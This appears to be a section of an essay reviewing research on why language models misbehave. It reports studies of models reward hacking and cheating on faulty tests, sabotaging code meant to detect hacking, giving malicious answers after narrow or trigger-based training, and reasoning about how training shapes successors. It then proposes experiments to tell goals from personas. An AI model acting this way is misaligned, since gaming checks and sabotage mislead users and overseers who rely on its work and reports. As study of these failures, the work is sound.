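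Inconsistent actions can also serve a consistent goal, as when a burglar tries a different window every night. The tasks in the study also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not rewarded wrong ones. They expect systematic error to dominate if developers reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval.

The results count against the idea that a unified wrong goal causes most ordinary mistakes, but they don't favor specialized dispositions either. A specialized disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users in personal conversations, would also produce bias, because the model would make the same kind of mistake in every such conversation. Random error is a sign that no motive, broad or narrow, fully controls what the model does.

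### Narrow training that changes a model broadly

Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. They then asked the model a selection of questions unrelated to programming. It gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

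If training had only strengthened a habit of writing insecure code, the model's answers to these questions should not have changed. The model did not become malicious when it was trained on the same code but the users in the examples had asked for it to use in a security class, so the malice seems to have come from what the original examples implied about the character of the assistant who wrote the code. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only if a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and it gave malicious answers mostly when that phrase was present. This fits the hypothesis of a switchable character, although most of the answers were still normal.

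In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to respond to one kind of content. One feature, which they called a toxic persona, was much more active after the harmful training. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the retrained model give fewer. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely repaired the retrained model.

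A similar change can happen in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with rewards on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

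Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. When the training prompts instead said that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. That drop is hard to explain if rewards only strengthen whatever a model does. It is easier to explain if the model also learns what kind of character would cheat in that situation, because an assistant that cheats with permission is not being dishonest.

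In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use this idea to explain a wider range of evidence. They propose that post-training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant, from the many a model learned in pretraining. They leave open whether the network has aims apart from the Assistant's.

A simpler possible explanation of the toxic feature is that the network learned a broad disposition to give harmful answers, without learning a whole character. If it had learned a character, other traits, such as its way of speaking, view of itself and loyalties, should change along with its honesty.

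### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

A model's behavior can also change greatly without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which every correct solution failed one of the tests because that test was faulty. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code designed to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

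Only 7 percent of agents broke the rule when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained a cheat labeled as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. The weights and the rule were the same in both cases. Other models from OpenAI also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

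This is strong evidence that context matters, but a unified goal could produce much of the same behavior. An agent that wanted only to have its work accepted would follow the rule until it learned that cheating gets work accepted. One sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 single agents cheat. Without that sentence, and with no earlier submissions to read, only 4 of 68 cheated.

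Other results fit this explanation less well. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one, though an agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to. Vaid suggests that a teammate's code also supplies a method, and language models readily copy methods they see in a prompt. Warnings also had some effect. After an honest teammate's warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82 percent cheated if it said the cheat had been accepted.

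Cheating carried over to new problems only to a limited extent. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

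So the tendency seems to depend mostly on what the agent has recently read. It could be a specialized disposition to copy accepted work, or a temporary change of character. If the agent's character had changed, an agent that had just cheated should also be more willing to lie to a user or break a promise. Vaid tested only programming problems, so the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

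### Reasoning about later models

A model with a goal that extends beyond its current task might care about what its successors will do. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

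*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also describes models that take later versions of themselves into account. This may be evidence of a unified goal, since a habit of completing tasks would not alone give a model reason to think about the next version. But the models reasoned this way only occasionally, and a conscientious character would also worry about teaching its successor bad habits. The evidence would be stronger if a model kept protecting the same aim when it played a different character, and accepted a lower reward to do so.

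### Tests that could separate the hypotheses

Motives are hard to infer from behavior because very different motives can lead to the same action. A model that admits a mistake during a safety test may be disposed to admit mistakes, may be playing an honest character, or may want a high score and suspect that the test rewards honesty. OpenAI found that some of its models reasoned so elaborately about what a task was testing that researchers could not easily tell whether a model thought it was being tested. Even a model that wants only a high score can fail a test it recognizes if it guesses wrongly what the test rewards.

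Researchers could separate the hypotheses by testing whether a trained tendency appears in a new domain, and whether it persists when the model plays a different character. For example, they could ask a model that has learned to cheat on programming tests to care for a simulated patient. If it treated the patient honestly, the cheating would look like a specialized disposition. If it deceived the patient but stopped when told to play a scrupulous nurse, a switchable character would be a more likely explanation than a unified goal.

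Researchers could also measure trade-offs. Suppose a model will give up two units of speed for one of accuracy, and three units of accuracy for one of safety. If it has a consistent ranking and these rates are constant, it should give up six units of speed for one of safety:

rate(speed, safety) = rate(speed, accuracy) × rate(accuracy, safety).

If a model has a unified goal, its exchange rates should be the same in a hospital and in a warehouse, after allowing for what speed and safety achieve in each. If it has specialized dispositions, the rates should vary with the situation. If it has a switchable character, the rates should stay the same until the character changes, and then all change together. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives changed when the wording changed. This is weak evidence against a unified goal, because the new wording may also have changed how the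 model interpreted the options.

Interventions inside the network test this more directly. Wang and colleagues changed many kinds of answers by adjusting one feature, which is evidence against entirely separate dispositions, but they did not look for a goal that stays the same when the character changes. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could use a simple formula to estimate a larger model's utilities from its internal activity, but information can be present in a network without affecting its behavior. Researchers could alter that activity so that a low-ranked outcome looks like a high-ranked one, then repeat Zhou and Ackerman's competition. If the model chose differently between pairs of outcomes but worked no harder for the newly preferred ones, the ranking would look more like a specialized disposition for answering such questions than a goal.
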